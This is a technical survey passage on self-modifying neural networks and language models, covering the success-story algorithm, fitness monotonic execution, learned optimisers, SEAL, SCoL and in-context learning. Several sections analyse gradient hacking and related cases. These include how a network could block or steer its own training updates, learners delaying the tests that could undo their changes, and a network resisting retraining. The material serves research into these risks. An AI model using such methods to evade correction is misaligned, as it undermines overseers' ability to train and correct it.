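Suppose the algorithm stores its first tag at time 100, when the total reward is 10. By time 200 the total is 30. The reward rate since the tag is 0.2, compared with 0.15 since the start, so the algorithm keeps the changes and stores a second tag. By time 300 the total is 45. The rate since the second tag is 0.15, which is lower than the 0.175 since the first, so the algorithm undoes everything the learner changed after time 200. It keeps the older changes because 0.175 is still higher than the rate since the start, which is 0.15.

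An early change gets credit for all the reward that follows it, including reward that depends on later changes, so the algorithm can favour changes that prepare the learner to learn. But in a life that never repeats, each change is observed only once, and the algorithm assumes that changes that have passed every test so far will remain useful.

Schmidhuber and colleagues first combined the test with a hand-designed learning rule. The rule searched for short programs that led an agent to a series of goals in a maze, and made the instructions in successful programs more likely. After the agent found the fifth goal, its policy was too specialised to that goal's shortest solution. The agent then went too long without enough reward, so the test undid some changes, which made the sixth goal easier to find. Over the whole experiment, the test reduced the search from 1.82 million steps to 873,000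 and kept only about 6 percent of the changes.

In the second experiment, the learner had to produce its own changes with IncProb. It learned to compute five functions of increasing difficulty, from x + y to (x + y − z)⁸. It computed the last one almost perfectly after about 100 million trials, whereas random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials. Of roughly 500,000 self-modifications, about 200 remained at the end. The learner's use of IncProb rose sharply soon after the start and fell sharply once it had little left to learn. The gradual increase in difficulty also helped, and the experiment did not compare the learner with a fixed learning rule, so it does not show how much self-modification contributed.

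### The learner can delay its own test

The test cannot run until the learner ends its current series of changes by executing another instruction, EndSelfMod. That instruction disables IncProb until the learner has received a certain number of non-zero rewards, and then the test runs. In the general design the learner also chooses that number, but the researchers fixed it at five in the function experiment. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that self-modifications can "temporarily protect the learner from performance evaluations".

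Letting the learner control when its changes are evaluated is useful because rewards can arrive long after the changes that earned them, and nobody knows in advance how long to wait. The learner can learn to wait long enough. But the same control could protect a harmful change, such as one that makes EndSelfMod less likely.

Two features limit this protection. No probability in the table can fall below 0.001, so EndSelfMod is always possible. The clock also keeps running until the test, so a long period with little reward counts against the learner.

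A well-timed test doesn't provide lasting protection either. In the earlier example, suppose the learner had a lucky streak after time 200 and triggered a test at time 250, with a total reward of 42. The reward rate would be 0.24 since the second tag and 0.21 since the first, so the changes would pass. If the total at time 300 were again 45, the rate since time 250 would be only 0.06. The next test would delete the tag from time 250, then undo the earlier changes too, because the rate since the second tag (0.15) would now be lower than the rate since the first (0.175).

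The method's weak point is that its test waits for rewards. In the function experiment, each reward was either 1 or 0, so only correct answers brought the test closer. A change that made correct answers rarer would also have delayed the test that could undo it. Schmidhuber and colleagues did not examine whether their learner ever benefited from this delay. It could have done so without having any purpose, since a change that delays its own removal lasts longer whatever caused it.

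### Fitness monotonic execution

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, used neural networks and kept many versions instead of a single history. Their method, fitness monotonic execution, starts with one random network in a pool and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a network from the pool, favouring those with a higher average reward.
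2. Run it on the task for 1,000 steps while it rewrites its own weights.
3. Add the resulting network to the pool.

Each network has three layers of self-referential matrices, adapted from a 2022 design by Irie and colleagues. The changes it makes to itself vary from run to run because its actions, and sometimes the task, involve chance. The pool is divided into 100 performance ranges and keeps the 100 most recent networks in each. Networks in the better ranges are much more likely to be selected.

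The method never edits a weight itself. *Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) explains that a standard evolutionary algorithm would remain a part of the system that the networks could not change. They cannot change the selection rule either, but Kirsch wanted it to be as simple as possible so that it would build in few assumptions about how to learn.

The first task was a two-armed bandit, a choice between one option that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0. After about 40 self-modifications, the method found a network that always chose the better option. A hill-climbing baseline, which used the same selection rule but replaced the networks' own changes with random noise, did equally well, so self-modification brought no advantage on this task.

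On Cartpole, where a cart has to move left and right to keep a pole upright, the self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing. The best policy balanced the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber conclude that the method selected good ways of self-modifying as well as good policies. However, changes that a network computes from its inputs have more structure than random noise, so they might have been more useful from the start. That could explain the faster improvement even if the networks never got better at modifying themselves.

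In a third test, the bandit's two options swapped payoffs at random times. Only the networks that received the reward as an input learned to switch.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their method is a minimal meta-optimiser. Optimisers usually specify how to change a solution, but here the networks generate the changes and the method only selects among the results. Kirsch later called this an open semantic question. He also noted that, as expected on such simple tasks, the system settled on a fixed solution instead of continuing to improve.

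### When selection improves the way a system changes

*Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* (Frans and Witkowski, 2021) tested whether selection based only on current performance can improve self-modification. It used simulated genomes made of two numbers. The first was the genome's fitness, and the second set how much the first could change in its offspring. When many genomes survived each generation, the second number rose steadily, although it did not affect a genome's own fitness. It showed no clear trend when only the fittest genome survived.

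Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023), in *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, proved a similar result for genomes made of longer chains of numbers. The first number is fitness, the second adds to the first in every generation, the third adds to the second, and so on. Suppose genome A is (10, 2, 0), genome B is (10, 1, 3), and there are no random mutations. A is fitter after one generation, by 12 to 11, but B is fitter after two, by 15 to 14. If only the best genome survives each generation, B disappears before its third number can raise its fitness. Lu and colleagues showed that in this simple setting, selection favours higher-order numbers if and only if more than one genome survives.

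The pool in fitness monotonic execution could hold up to 10,000 networks, so it had room for networks that improve late, like B. The method's greedy version, which always runs the current best network, would probably lose them. The success-story algorithm keeps only one history, but it can still favor changes that prepare for later gains because it delays evaluating each change.

*Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger experimental evidence. A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Each hypernetwork in the paper generates a controller for the task and is scored on how well that controller performs. It also generates random changes to copies of itself, which become its offspring. It computes its own mutation rates, which set the size of these changes, and its offspring inherit the weights that compute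 them.

The researchers tested populations of 30 on a version of Cartpole in which left and right swapped after 600 generations and swapped back after 1,000. In all ten runs, the best hypernetworks recovered a perfect score of 500 steps after both swaps. None of the five other evolutionary algorithms did so consistently. The hypernetwork populations became more varied soon after each swap, although no schedule controlled this. One of the other algorithms produced far more variation but still didn't recover reliably, so variation alone was not enough.

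As in the success-story algorithm, engineers set a minimum. They always added a little noise to the offspring so that variation never stopped completely. Otherwise, a hypernetwork that set all its mutation rates to zero would produce identical copies, and its descendants could never raise the rates again.

### Learned optimisers that train themselves

An optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into weight changes. Engineers designed the common ones, such as Adam. A learned optimiser is a neural network that does the same job, and a hand-designed optimiser usually trains it. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) used finished learned optimisers to train new ones. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) started with ten randomly initialised ones and had them train one another.

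The system has three levels. At the lowest, learned optimisers train ordinary models on many kinds of task, such as classifying images and modelling language. At the middle level, learned optimisers from the same population update the weights of those optimisers. At the top, selection determines which optimisers continue. About every three hours, the program compared two optimisers on 100 tasks and kept the better one's weights and the optimiser training it. Half the time, it then assigned a different trainer at random.

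At first the optimisers learned slowly or diverged, because none of them could train anything well. Selection kept the slightly better ones, which trained the others a little better. After several days they performed as well as Adam did with a single learning rate for all tasks. They then improved faster, and later outperformed Adam even when the researchers tuned its learning rate for each task. The run took ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores.

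This system still used gradients. Hand-written code computed how an optimiser's weights affected its results, and a learned optimiser determined how to use that information. Metz and colleagues report that the population also stabilised training. They measured performance only on the kinds of task used in training. They also did not include a version without selection, so it is hard to separate the effect of selection from that of the gradients.

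### What selection fails to remove

Each system combines changes that it produces itself with a test that it cannot rewrite.

| System | Source of the changes | What determines which changes last | Fixed by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success-story algorithm | The learner's own instructions | Reward per unit of time before and after the changes | Reward, comparison rule, minimum probabilities |
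| Fitness monotonic execution | Self-referential matrices | Average reward, which sets how often a network runs | Reward, selection rule, length of each run |
| Self-evolving hypernetworks | Random changes that each hypernetwork scales | Rank by task score | Reward, number of survivors, minimum noise |
| Self-trained optimisers | Learned optimisers that apply gradients | Comparisons of two optimisers on 100 tasks | Tasks, gradient calculation, comparison rule |

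Only the success-story algorithm lets the learner influence when its test runs. All four tests are coarser than a gradient, which estimates the effect of each weight separately. Selection scores a whole system, so a useless change can survive alongside a useful one. In the success-story algorithm, all the changes made between two tests are kept or undone together. In the maze experiment, the agent's final solutions were better when the researchers reset its policy each time they added a goal. Schmidhuber and colleagues attributed the worse solutions without resets to "evolutionary ballast" from earlier solutions.

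Similarly, if a strong self-trained optimiser gets a new, mediocre trainer and wins its next comparison, the program could keep that trainer too, although an earlier one produced most of the optimiser's improvement.

Yom (2026), in *Greedy dynamical meta-learning*, argues that measured reward lags behind the qualities that produce it. In a simple simulation, a hidden ability drifts at random and decays, while performance rises faster when the ability is high. On the best path, ability peaked at about time 0.25 and performance at 0.6, and the paths were easiest to tell apart at about 1. A program that waited until then and continued from the winner's current state would have lost the ability that made it win. Yom proposes saving a copy earlier, running it forward to measure its performance, and continuing from the saved copy if it wins. No experiment has yet tested this on a trained agent.

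Fitness monotonic execution stores a network's weights from the end of a run, but scores them by reward earned while the weights were still changing. A network that damages itself in the last few steps can therefore enter the pool with a good score, and the damage shows only if the program runs the network again.

Selection can only favor what a test measures, even if the test is perfectly timed. Pedersen and colleagues also trained hypernetworks to control a four-legged robot. In every run, the score stayed at about 1,000 for some time while the robot stood still to avoid the penalties for falling. The robot eventually walked and scored above 2,000 in all the runs, but until then selection preserved whatever helped it stand still.

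A stricter test would require proof that a change is useful. *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) describes the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help it achieve its specified goal. Kirsch considers such proofs hard to find in practice, especially for neural networks, so fitness monotonic execution relies on measured reward instead.

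Engineers still chose that reward in all of these experiments. Kirsch argues that a system meant to improve itself indefinitely would have to generate its own reward, and suggests rewarding it for acquiring computing resources. Selection would then favour any change that brought in more computing power, whether or not it made the system better at anything else.

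## Writing an update compared with influencing a gradient

A fast weight programmer computes changes to its own weights, while Pope's network only influenced changes that gradient descent computed outside the network. Self-writes and gradient hacking differ in what changes, what computes the change, how long the change lasts, and whether training rewards its later effects.

| | Ordinary training | Self-write in a meta-trained network | Gradient hacking |
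|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Permanent weights, θ | Temporary weights, W(t) | Permanent weights, θ |
| What computes the change | Gradient descent | The network's forward pass | Gradient descent, using behaviour or data that the model has affected |
| How long it lasts | Until later training changes it | Usually until the sequence ends | Until later training changes it |
| Does training reward later effects? | No | Yes, within the training sequence | Normally no |

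Ngo's *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* also requires a gradient hacker to use knowledge of how training could proceed that the training algorithm does not take into account.

### Credit for later effects

Suppose a network starts a sequence with one fast weight, w₀, and changes it by an amount Δ that depends on w₀. A later error depends on the new weight, w₁ = w₀ + Δ. The outer loop differentiates through the write, so its gradient for the starting weight is:

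dL(w₁)/dw₀ = L′(w₁) × (1 + dΔ/dw₀)

L′ is the slope of the loss. The 1 in the bracket is the direct effect of w₀ on w₁, and dΔ/dw₀ is its effect through the write.

An ordinary training step also changes the current weights by an amount that depends on them. But gradient descent uses only L′(θ(k)), the slope at the current weights. It has no term for how those weights affect the next update, so it doesn't adjust a weight based on whether it makes that update more or less useful.

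*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives a gradient for the starting weights of an agent that learns alongside others. The gradient has three terms, which cover the effect of the agent's current weights on its present behaviour, on its own later weights, and on what the other agents learn. An ordinary policy gradient, which makes rewarded actions more likely, contains only the first term.

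Leaving a term out of the outer loop's gradient can reverse the direction of training. In an example that Kim and colleagues use, one agent controls a number *a* and receives the reward *ab*, while its opponent controls *b* and receives −*ab*. Each takes one gradient step, and the outer loop then scores the first agent. If *a* and *b* both start at 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, *a* rises to 1.5, *b* falls to 0.5, and the reward is 0.75. An outer loop that ignores how *a* affects the opponent's step computes a gradient of 0.5 and raises the starting value of *a*. But a higher *a* makes the opponent cut *b* further, and including that effect changes the gradient to −0.25. Starting *a* at 0.9 would give a reward of 0.77, compared with 0.72 for starting it at 1.1.

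Even meta-learning can leave out part of a network's influence on its own updates. In reinforcement learning, an agent's weights affect an update in two ways: they determine how the agent responds to experience, and they produce the actions that generate that experience. Gurumurthy, Kumar and Sycara (2019), in *MAME*, explain that standard MAML optimises how the agent responds but does not credit it for generating useful experience. In their example, an agent has to find a goal hidden in a semicircle. It should wander before the update and go straight to the goal afterwards, but MAML does not reward the wandering for the better update it makes possible. Two methods developed after MAML, E-MAML and ProMP, restore this credit.

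### A gate that shuts off learning

A small example shows what happens when a network blocks its own gradient and no outer loop rewards later effects. The network multiplies a weight w by a gate g, so its output is y = g·w. The target is 1, the loss is ½(y − 1)², and the learning rate is 0.1. At the start, g = 0 and w = 0.5, so y = 0.

The gradient for w is (y − 1) × g = 0, so the closed gate keeps w unchanged on the first step. The gradient for g is (y − 1) × w = −0.5, so gradient descent raises the gate to 0.05. From the next step on, w changes too. After ten steps g is about 0.48, w is 0.68 and the output is 0.32. Training ends with g near 0.94, w near 1.06 and an output of 1.

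Leo Gao's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* explains why such a gate only seems to reshape the loss that w is trained on. The loss is one fixed function of g and w, and changing either number only moves the network to another point on it. If g stays at 0, the loss is the same for every value of w, and if g stays at 1, the loss has a minimum at w = 1. But gradient descent also trains the gate, and the gate drifts. Gao had hoped to build a gradient hacker by hand with stable steering weights, but found this drift in every architecture that was not contrived.

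Gao concludes that a gradient hacker must either settle at a minimum of the training loss that also suits its own objective, exploit a weakness that keeps the optimizer from reaching a minimum, or change the loss by affecting the data, as a model can in reinforcement learning.

The gate does stay closed in some cases. If w is also 0, both gradients are 0, so neither number changes. This is a saddle point, where the loss is flat but moving in some directions would lower it. Moving both numbers to 0.01 leads gradient descent to g = w = 1, while moving both to −0.01 leads it to g = w = −1. The final output is 1 in both cases. Ngo suggests that a gradient hacker would have the most influence at such points, because a tiny difference there decides where training goes. The gate also stays closed if it is the output of a ReLU whose input is negative, which is why training could not change the constant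 output of Pope's network.

Ngo also argues that influence could matter even if gradient descent eventually removes it. Training acts on both the weights behind a decision to steer and the weights the decision is meant to change. If the decision comes from general reasoning and knowledge of the world, the weights behind it may be robust enough to change much less than the weights it targets. In the example above, the gate had to move before w could, so the protection lasted for one step.

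### A network that writes nothing

A self-writing network could try to protect a fast weight by setting its write strength to zero. Take the delta rule with one weight:

w₁ = w₀ + β(v − w₀)

The starting weight w₀ is 0.5, the new value v is 1 and β is 0. The output is w₁, and the target, loss and learning rate are the same as before. The network writes nothing, so it outputs 0.5.

The outer loop differentiates through the write even though the write's size is zero. The gradient for β is (y − 1) × (v − w₀) = −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, so β rises to 0.025 and the network begins to write. If the outer loop also trains w₀, its gradient is −0.5 and the starting weight rises to 0.55, so the network also loses the value it was preserving by not writing.

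The outer loop also weakens harmful writes, as it did in the DeltaNet example, and corrects the values they store. If v is 0 and β is 0.5, the write lowers the weight to 0.25. The gradient for v is then −0.375, so gradient descent raises the value the network writes next time.

These corrections depend on the outer loop tracing the error back through w₁. If it treated w₁ as a constant, the gradients for β and v would both be 0. The corrections can also be very slow. Most of the networks in earlier sections compute β with a sigmoid function, which is almost flat near 0. At β = 0.001, the gradient for the sigmoid's input is about −0.00025, a thousandth of the gradient for β itself. This flatness protects β from correction, and it would do the same for a sigmoid gate in an ordinary network.

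### Self-writing adds no new functions

The delta-rule calculation would give the same result if w were an activation instead of a weight. Kirsch and Schmidhuber generalize this observation in a proof about self-referential networks and networks with memory.

Let φ stand for all the numbers in a self-referential network, including its weights, and let G be the rule that turns φ and an input into the next φ and an output. Now build an ordinary recurrent network with frozen weights and a memory h:

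1. Set the starting memory to a copy of the starting φ.
2. Choose frozen weights that carry out the rule G.
3. At each step, read φ(t) from the memory, compute φ(t+1) and the output, and store φ(t+1) in the memory.

The two networks give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. Conversely, a recurrent network with frozen weights is a self-referential network that rewrites some of its numbers with the values they already have.

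The proof assumes that both kinds of network are large and flexible enough. Copying a self-referential matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 entries requires a memory of a million numbers, and a fully connected recurrent network with a million units has a trillion weights. Self-reference can therefore produce the same behaviour with far fewer weights.

If an outer loop trains the starting values, self-writing does not let a network represent any steering strategy that a frozen network could not carry out in its activations. Using gradient descent to compute the change also makes little difference in principle, because Finn and Levine showed that one gradient step from suitable starting weights can approximate any learning algorithm.

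Networks that compute the same function can still train differently. For example, y = w with w = 0.5 and y = g·w with g = 0.5 and w = 1 both output 0.5. After one training step towards a target of 1, the first outputs 0.55 and the second about 0.564. Kirsch and Schmidhuber note that such differences may make one architecture easier to optimise than another.

The equivalence also fails without an outer optimizer, because nothing would set a frozen network's weights. This is why fitness monotonic execution uses self-referential networks. Kirsch and Schmidhuber add that engineers might be able to leave some weights at random values if the rest of the network could still modify itself enough, but they did not explore this.

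### How an outer loop can reveal an incentive

Ordinary training gives a learner no credit for later effects, so it can keep the learner from exploiting them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether adding an outer loop removes this safeguard in learners that can change the data they will receive later. An incentive to change that data is present if doing so would improve performance, and hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent.

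One test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next step's by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −0.5. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect. They counted cooperation as a failure because it meant the agent was giving up current reward to improve its future situation.

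In the other test, a network predicts two random numbers that average zero. The best immediate prediction is zero for both. But if the network predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly zero at the next step. The network can therefore make its next task easier by making a larger error now.

With ordinary gradient-based training, the learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes the learning rates. The performance measure stayed the same, but learners in large populations now often failed, especially when the intervals were short.

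Part of the result can be explained by the outer loop scoring several steps together, which can reward an early sacrifice. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. They suggest that selection was acting on a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. A new defector earns 0.5 once, but if it keeps defecting it then earns −0.5, less than the 0 of a steady cooperator, so selection can remove it.

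A similar correlation misled an agent with no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, learned to cooperate most of the time, but only when the researchers gave the agent a particular starting memory and state. Meta-learning is thus not the only way to reveal a hidden incentive.

The researchers also moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from a sacrifice went to another learner. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level without an outer loop, though the agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time with only ten learners and one-step intervals.

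In a simulated news service, recommending an article increased users' interest in its topic and changed which users came back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more. At equal accuracy above 60 percent, it caused larger shifts than ordinary training did. Moving learners between copies of the service did not noticeably reduce the shifts. Krueger and colleagues had expected this, because the copies end up with different users and so need different recommendations.

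The self-writing networks in earlier sections have outer loops designed to reward the later effects of their weight updates. Within a training sequence, such a network should learn to accept lower accuracy now in exchange for better weights later whenever this lowers the total loss. The same training does not reward it for influencing the next outer step, unless a further loop scores the result of several outer steps.

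### Effects that the outer loop does not measure

An outer loop can correct only the effects that it measures. Suppose a weight starts at 0.5, its ideal value is 1, and the network adds 0.1 to it in every sequence. If the weight never resets, the first five writes bring it to 1. The next five take it to 1.5, as far from the ideal as it began, and it keeps growing. If the outer loop trained on runs of five sequences, each write would reduce the loss, so training would not weaken the writes.

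Unmeasured effects can help or do harm. They helped the game-playing agent that lost its advantage when its matrix was reset every 50 steps. They did harm when Schlag and colleagues carried additive fast weights from one stretch of text to the next. The slower blocks of a continuum memory raise the same issue because they hold their changes for longer.

Permanently saving fast weights removes another safeguard, because after a bad write, every later write starts from the damaged weights. Unless the outer loop trains on equally long histories, it never covers many of the states the network will reach in use.

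### SEAL, a language model that writes its own training data

A language model can also influence a gradient by writing the text that the gradient is computed from. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) calls this text a self-edit and the method SEAL. The model reads a passage and lists its implications. Ordinary fine-tuning then trains a small set of added weights on that list, and the researchers ask the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the passage again.

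SEAL has two loops:

θ′ = FineTune(θ, self-edit)

θ(k+1) = RL(θ(k), self-edit, reward)

The inner loop produces a temporary model, θ′, whose answers determine the reward. The outer loop then goes back to θ(k) and trains it to write more self-edits like the successful ones. In the main experiments, each self-edit therefore affects the lasting weights only through its reward.

SEAL's model influences its weight update but does not compute it. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code, whereas SEAL's model supplies only training data and settings for a fixed update procedure. Unlike ordinary training, SEAL explicitly rewards the model for how well it influences its next gradient update.

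The outer loop includes only part of this influence. A self-edit's reward depends both on the text and on how the current weights respond to training on it. Zweiger and colleagues treat the reward as fixed with respect to the weights, so their method reinforces writing useful text but doesn't optimize the weights to learn well from it. Standard MAML instead optimizes the weights to learn well from given experience, without reinforcing behaviour that generates useful experience.

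The training worked in both of SEAL's test settings. Before any update, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 32.7 percent of questions about the passages correctly. Fine-tuning on a passage alone raised this to 33.5 percent, and adding implications that the untrained model had written raised it to 39.7 percent. After two rounds of outer-loop training, the model's self-edits raised it to 47.0 percent, slightly above the 46.3 percent reached with implications written by the larger GPT-4.1.

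In the other setting, a 1-billion-parameter model saw a few examples of a visual puzzle and chose how to turn them into training data, what learning rate to use, and how many passes to make. Its self-edits led to a correct answer 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent before outer-loop training. The researchers selected only puzzles the model could solve with good settings, and they tested it on just eight.

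SEAL's outer loop scored each self-edit after a single update and did not penalise forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues kept the changes and applied self-edits one after another, the model gradually lost what it had learned from earlier passages.

### Training a model on the edits it keeps

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) addressed this with SCoL, described in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*. The model reads a passage and names up to ten of its 28 layers, and fine-tuning then changes only those layers. Each change is kept for the rest of the stream of 50 passages, so the updated model chooses the layers for the next passage. The reward counts correct answers about the new passage and subtracts any loss of accuracy on earlier ones. After the stream ends, the outer loop restores the starting weights and trains them to make higher-scoring choices more likely.

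The researchers tested the model on streams of 100 passages, twice the length used in training. The table shows accuracy on each passage immediately after its update, and accuracy on earlier passages at the end of the stream.

| Method | Immediately after the update (%) | At the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| SEAL, with all changes kept | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| SCoL without the penalty for forgetting | 34.3 | 14.6 |
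| SCoL | 35.4 | 20.5 |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8 | 20.1 |

The penalty reduced forgetting, and the benefit carried over to streams longer than those in training. But always choosing the last ten layers preserved almost as much of the earlier material, so the model's own choices mainly helped it learn new passages. By the end of the stream, SCoL's accumulated updates had also made it worse at answering questions about earlier passages than the original model, which had never read them.

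SCoL's outer loop also doesn't account for all of a choice's later effects. It compares possible choices for the same passage by their immediate reward. It penalizes a choice that damages earlier learning, but doesn't reward one for making later updates work better.

### Permanent edits without a gradient

Two projects from November 2026 let language models themselves calculate changes to permanent weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems and a programming session that blocked gradients and optimizers. The model could test an edit on practice problems before submitting it. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8 percent. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that included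 a final check on reserved problems. A 9-billion-parameter model in the same family submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero.

Each of those sessions started from the original weights. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) instead kept the successful edits. In each generation, their model wrote eight programs that changed its weights, for example by weakening a pattern of activity that was stronger in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The researchers tested every edit on 500 problems that the model could not read, and merged the best edit into the weights if it raised the score. The edited model then wrote the next set.

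Four of the five generations produced an improvement. Accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems rose from 76.30 to 77.75 percent, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. Zhang and Li give no margin of error for this gain and did not compare the model's edits with random ones of the same size.

The model makes these edits to its own permanent weights, and no outer loop differentiates through them. An edit that makes the model better at the 500 problems passes the test even if it makes the model worse at writing future edits. In the delta-rule example, the outer loop could calculate how much a write strength of zero contributed to the error and correct the strength. Here, a generation without a successful edit leaves the weights unchanged, and no gradient trains the model to write edits.

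## Whether self-rewriting networks make self-steering easier to build or study

Zhang and Li's model could edit its permanent weights only because they gave it tools to do so. The fast weight designs build access to weights into the network. For example, the self-referential matrix of 2022 can read and overwrite itself. An ordinary network would have to develop both abilities during training.

### What built-in access supplies

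These designs also give a network far more numbers to change while it runs. Irie and colleagues point out that a standard recurrent layer with d units carries d numbers from one step to the next, while a self-referential matrix of similar size carries on the order of d². Kirsch and Schmidhuber prove that a network can update all of its own variables only if it uses some of them in several calculations at once. The outer product meets this requirement. In an ordinary network, gradient descent would have to produce similar wiring, which would last only if it lowered the loss.

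In the game experiments, the self-referential agent beat the LSTM on new levels with the same outer loop. This suggests that the agent's built-in ability to rewrite its own weights gave it a head start in learning useful ways to adapt.

Gradient hacking would have to affect a network's lasting weights, but a self-rewriting network can normally write only to temporary ones. The outer loop also trains the network to use this access in ways that lower the loss. Any strategy that built-in writing allows could also be carried out by a large enough recurrent network with frozen weights, using its activations.

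Irie and colleagues nevertheless warn that self-modification may eventually stop serving the outer loop's training objective, citing Hubinger and colleagues' paper on mesa-optimizers. This is most plausible when a matrix runs on sequences much longer than those it was trained on, because it could then reach states the outer loop never scored. Irie and colleagues did not test this and left designing tasks that measure self-improvement to future work.

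To test self-steering directly, researchers could take a self-rewriting network that already pursues some goal, train it with an outer loop that opposes the goal, and check whether the goal survives. None of the experiments in earlier sections did this. Pope's network resisted retraining, but it did not write its own weights, and its outer loop rewarded the resistance. The continual-learning network of Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber learned later tasks poorly, but only on sequences longer than those its outer loop had scored.

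Researchers have mostly studied other questions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) covers 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. Nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed, external measure of quality. Systems that also change this measure without human review are rare. Chen and colleagues describe measuring self-improvement well enough for governance as the field's most neglected area.

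### Looking for gradient descent inside trained transformers

A built-in ability to rewrite weights is a smaller advantage if ordinary networks develop inner learning rules by themselves. Two studies led by Johannes von Oswald looked for such rules in transformers. They also show how well researchers can identify an update rule that nobody built into the architecture.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) starts with a single layer of linear attention. The layer was given ten examples of a random linear function and had to predict the output for a new input. The researchers set one copy's weights by hand so that it performed exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples, then trained another copy from random weights and compared the two.

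On 10,000 new tasks, the two layers made nearly the same predictions, and the predictions responded to changes in the input in nearly the same way. Different algorithms can produce similar outputs, so the researchers also tested the mechanism:

- They compared the weights directly. After a simple correction for scale, the trained weights matched the hand-set ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets had the same loss.
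- They gave both layers larger inputs than in training, and their errors grew in the same way.
- They applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had trained for a single use. With its step size reduced, its error fell just as it does with repeated gradient steps.

Deeper networks were harder to identify. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. The researchers could match them with a variant that also transforms the inputs before each step:

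x ← (I − γXXᵀ) x

X contains all the example inputs, and γ is a small number. The transformation shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they are largest. With γ = 0.05, a direction in which the squared inputs add up to 8 shrinks to 0.6 of its size, while one in which they add up to 2 shrinks only to 0.9. This makes the directions more equal, so gradient descent can make progress in all of them at once. To match a five-layer network, the researchers had to tune a learning rate and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the trained and hand-set weights now increased the loss, so the evidence about the mechanism was weaker than for one layer.

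In the first study, the training tasks explicitly required learning from examples. The second, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), trained transformers only to predict the next item in artificial sequences of numbers. If s(t) is the item at time t, the proposed inner learner fits a matrix Φ by reducing:

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s(t+1) − Φ s(t)‖²

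To do this, the network first has to pair each item with the one before it. The researchers therefore predicted that early layers would combine neighbouring items, and tested this with probes, which are simple decoders that try to recover information from a network's activations. After training, a probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output, but not earlier ones. In other sequences, each item revealed only part of the underlying state, so a good prediction needed a longer history. For these sequences, the first layer's output contained several earlier items.

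The researchers concluded that next-item prediction alone had produced a gradient-based learner. They describe Φ as an implicit kind of fast weight, held in the transformer's short-term memory rather than its trained parameters. If they are right, ordinary training can produce an inner learner even in a network with no built-in way to write weights.

Later work supports this conclusion in simple cases. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns to take one gradient step if the starting points of its training sequences meet a certain condition, but that it recovers the true process behind the sequences only under a stricter one. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method rather than gradient descent,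 meaning that they also account for curvature, or how the gradient itself changes. The two accounts partly overlap, since the input transformation in the first study also corrects for curvature. Still, researchers can disagree about the update rule even in a small network that solves a textbook problem.

The evidence is much weaker for real language models. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) examined LLaMA-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. In a model of that size, the hand-set construction would make more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the key and query matrices zero. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. In another model, GPT-J, the ability to learn from examples stayed steady over a stretch of training while the weights kept changing, so that ability cannot depend on one exact setting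 of the weights.

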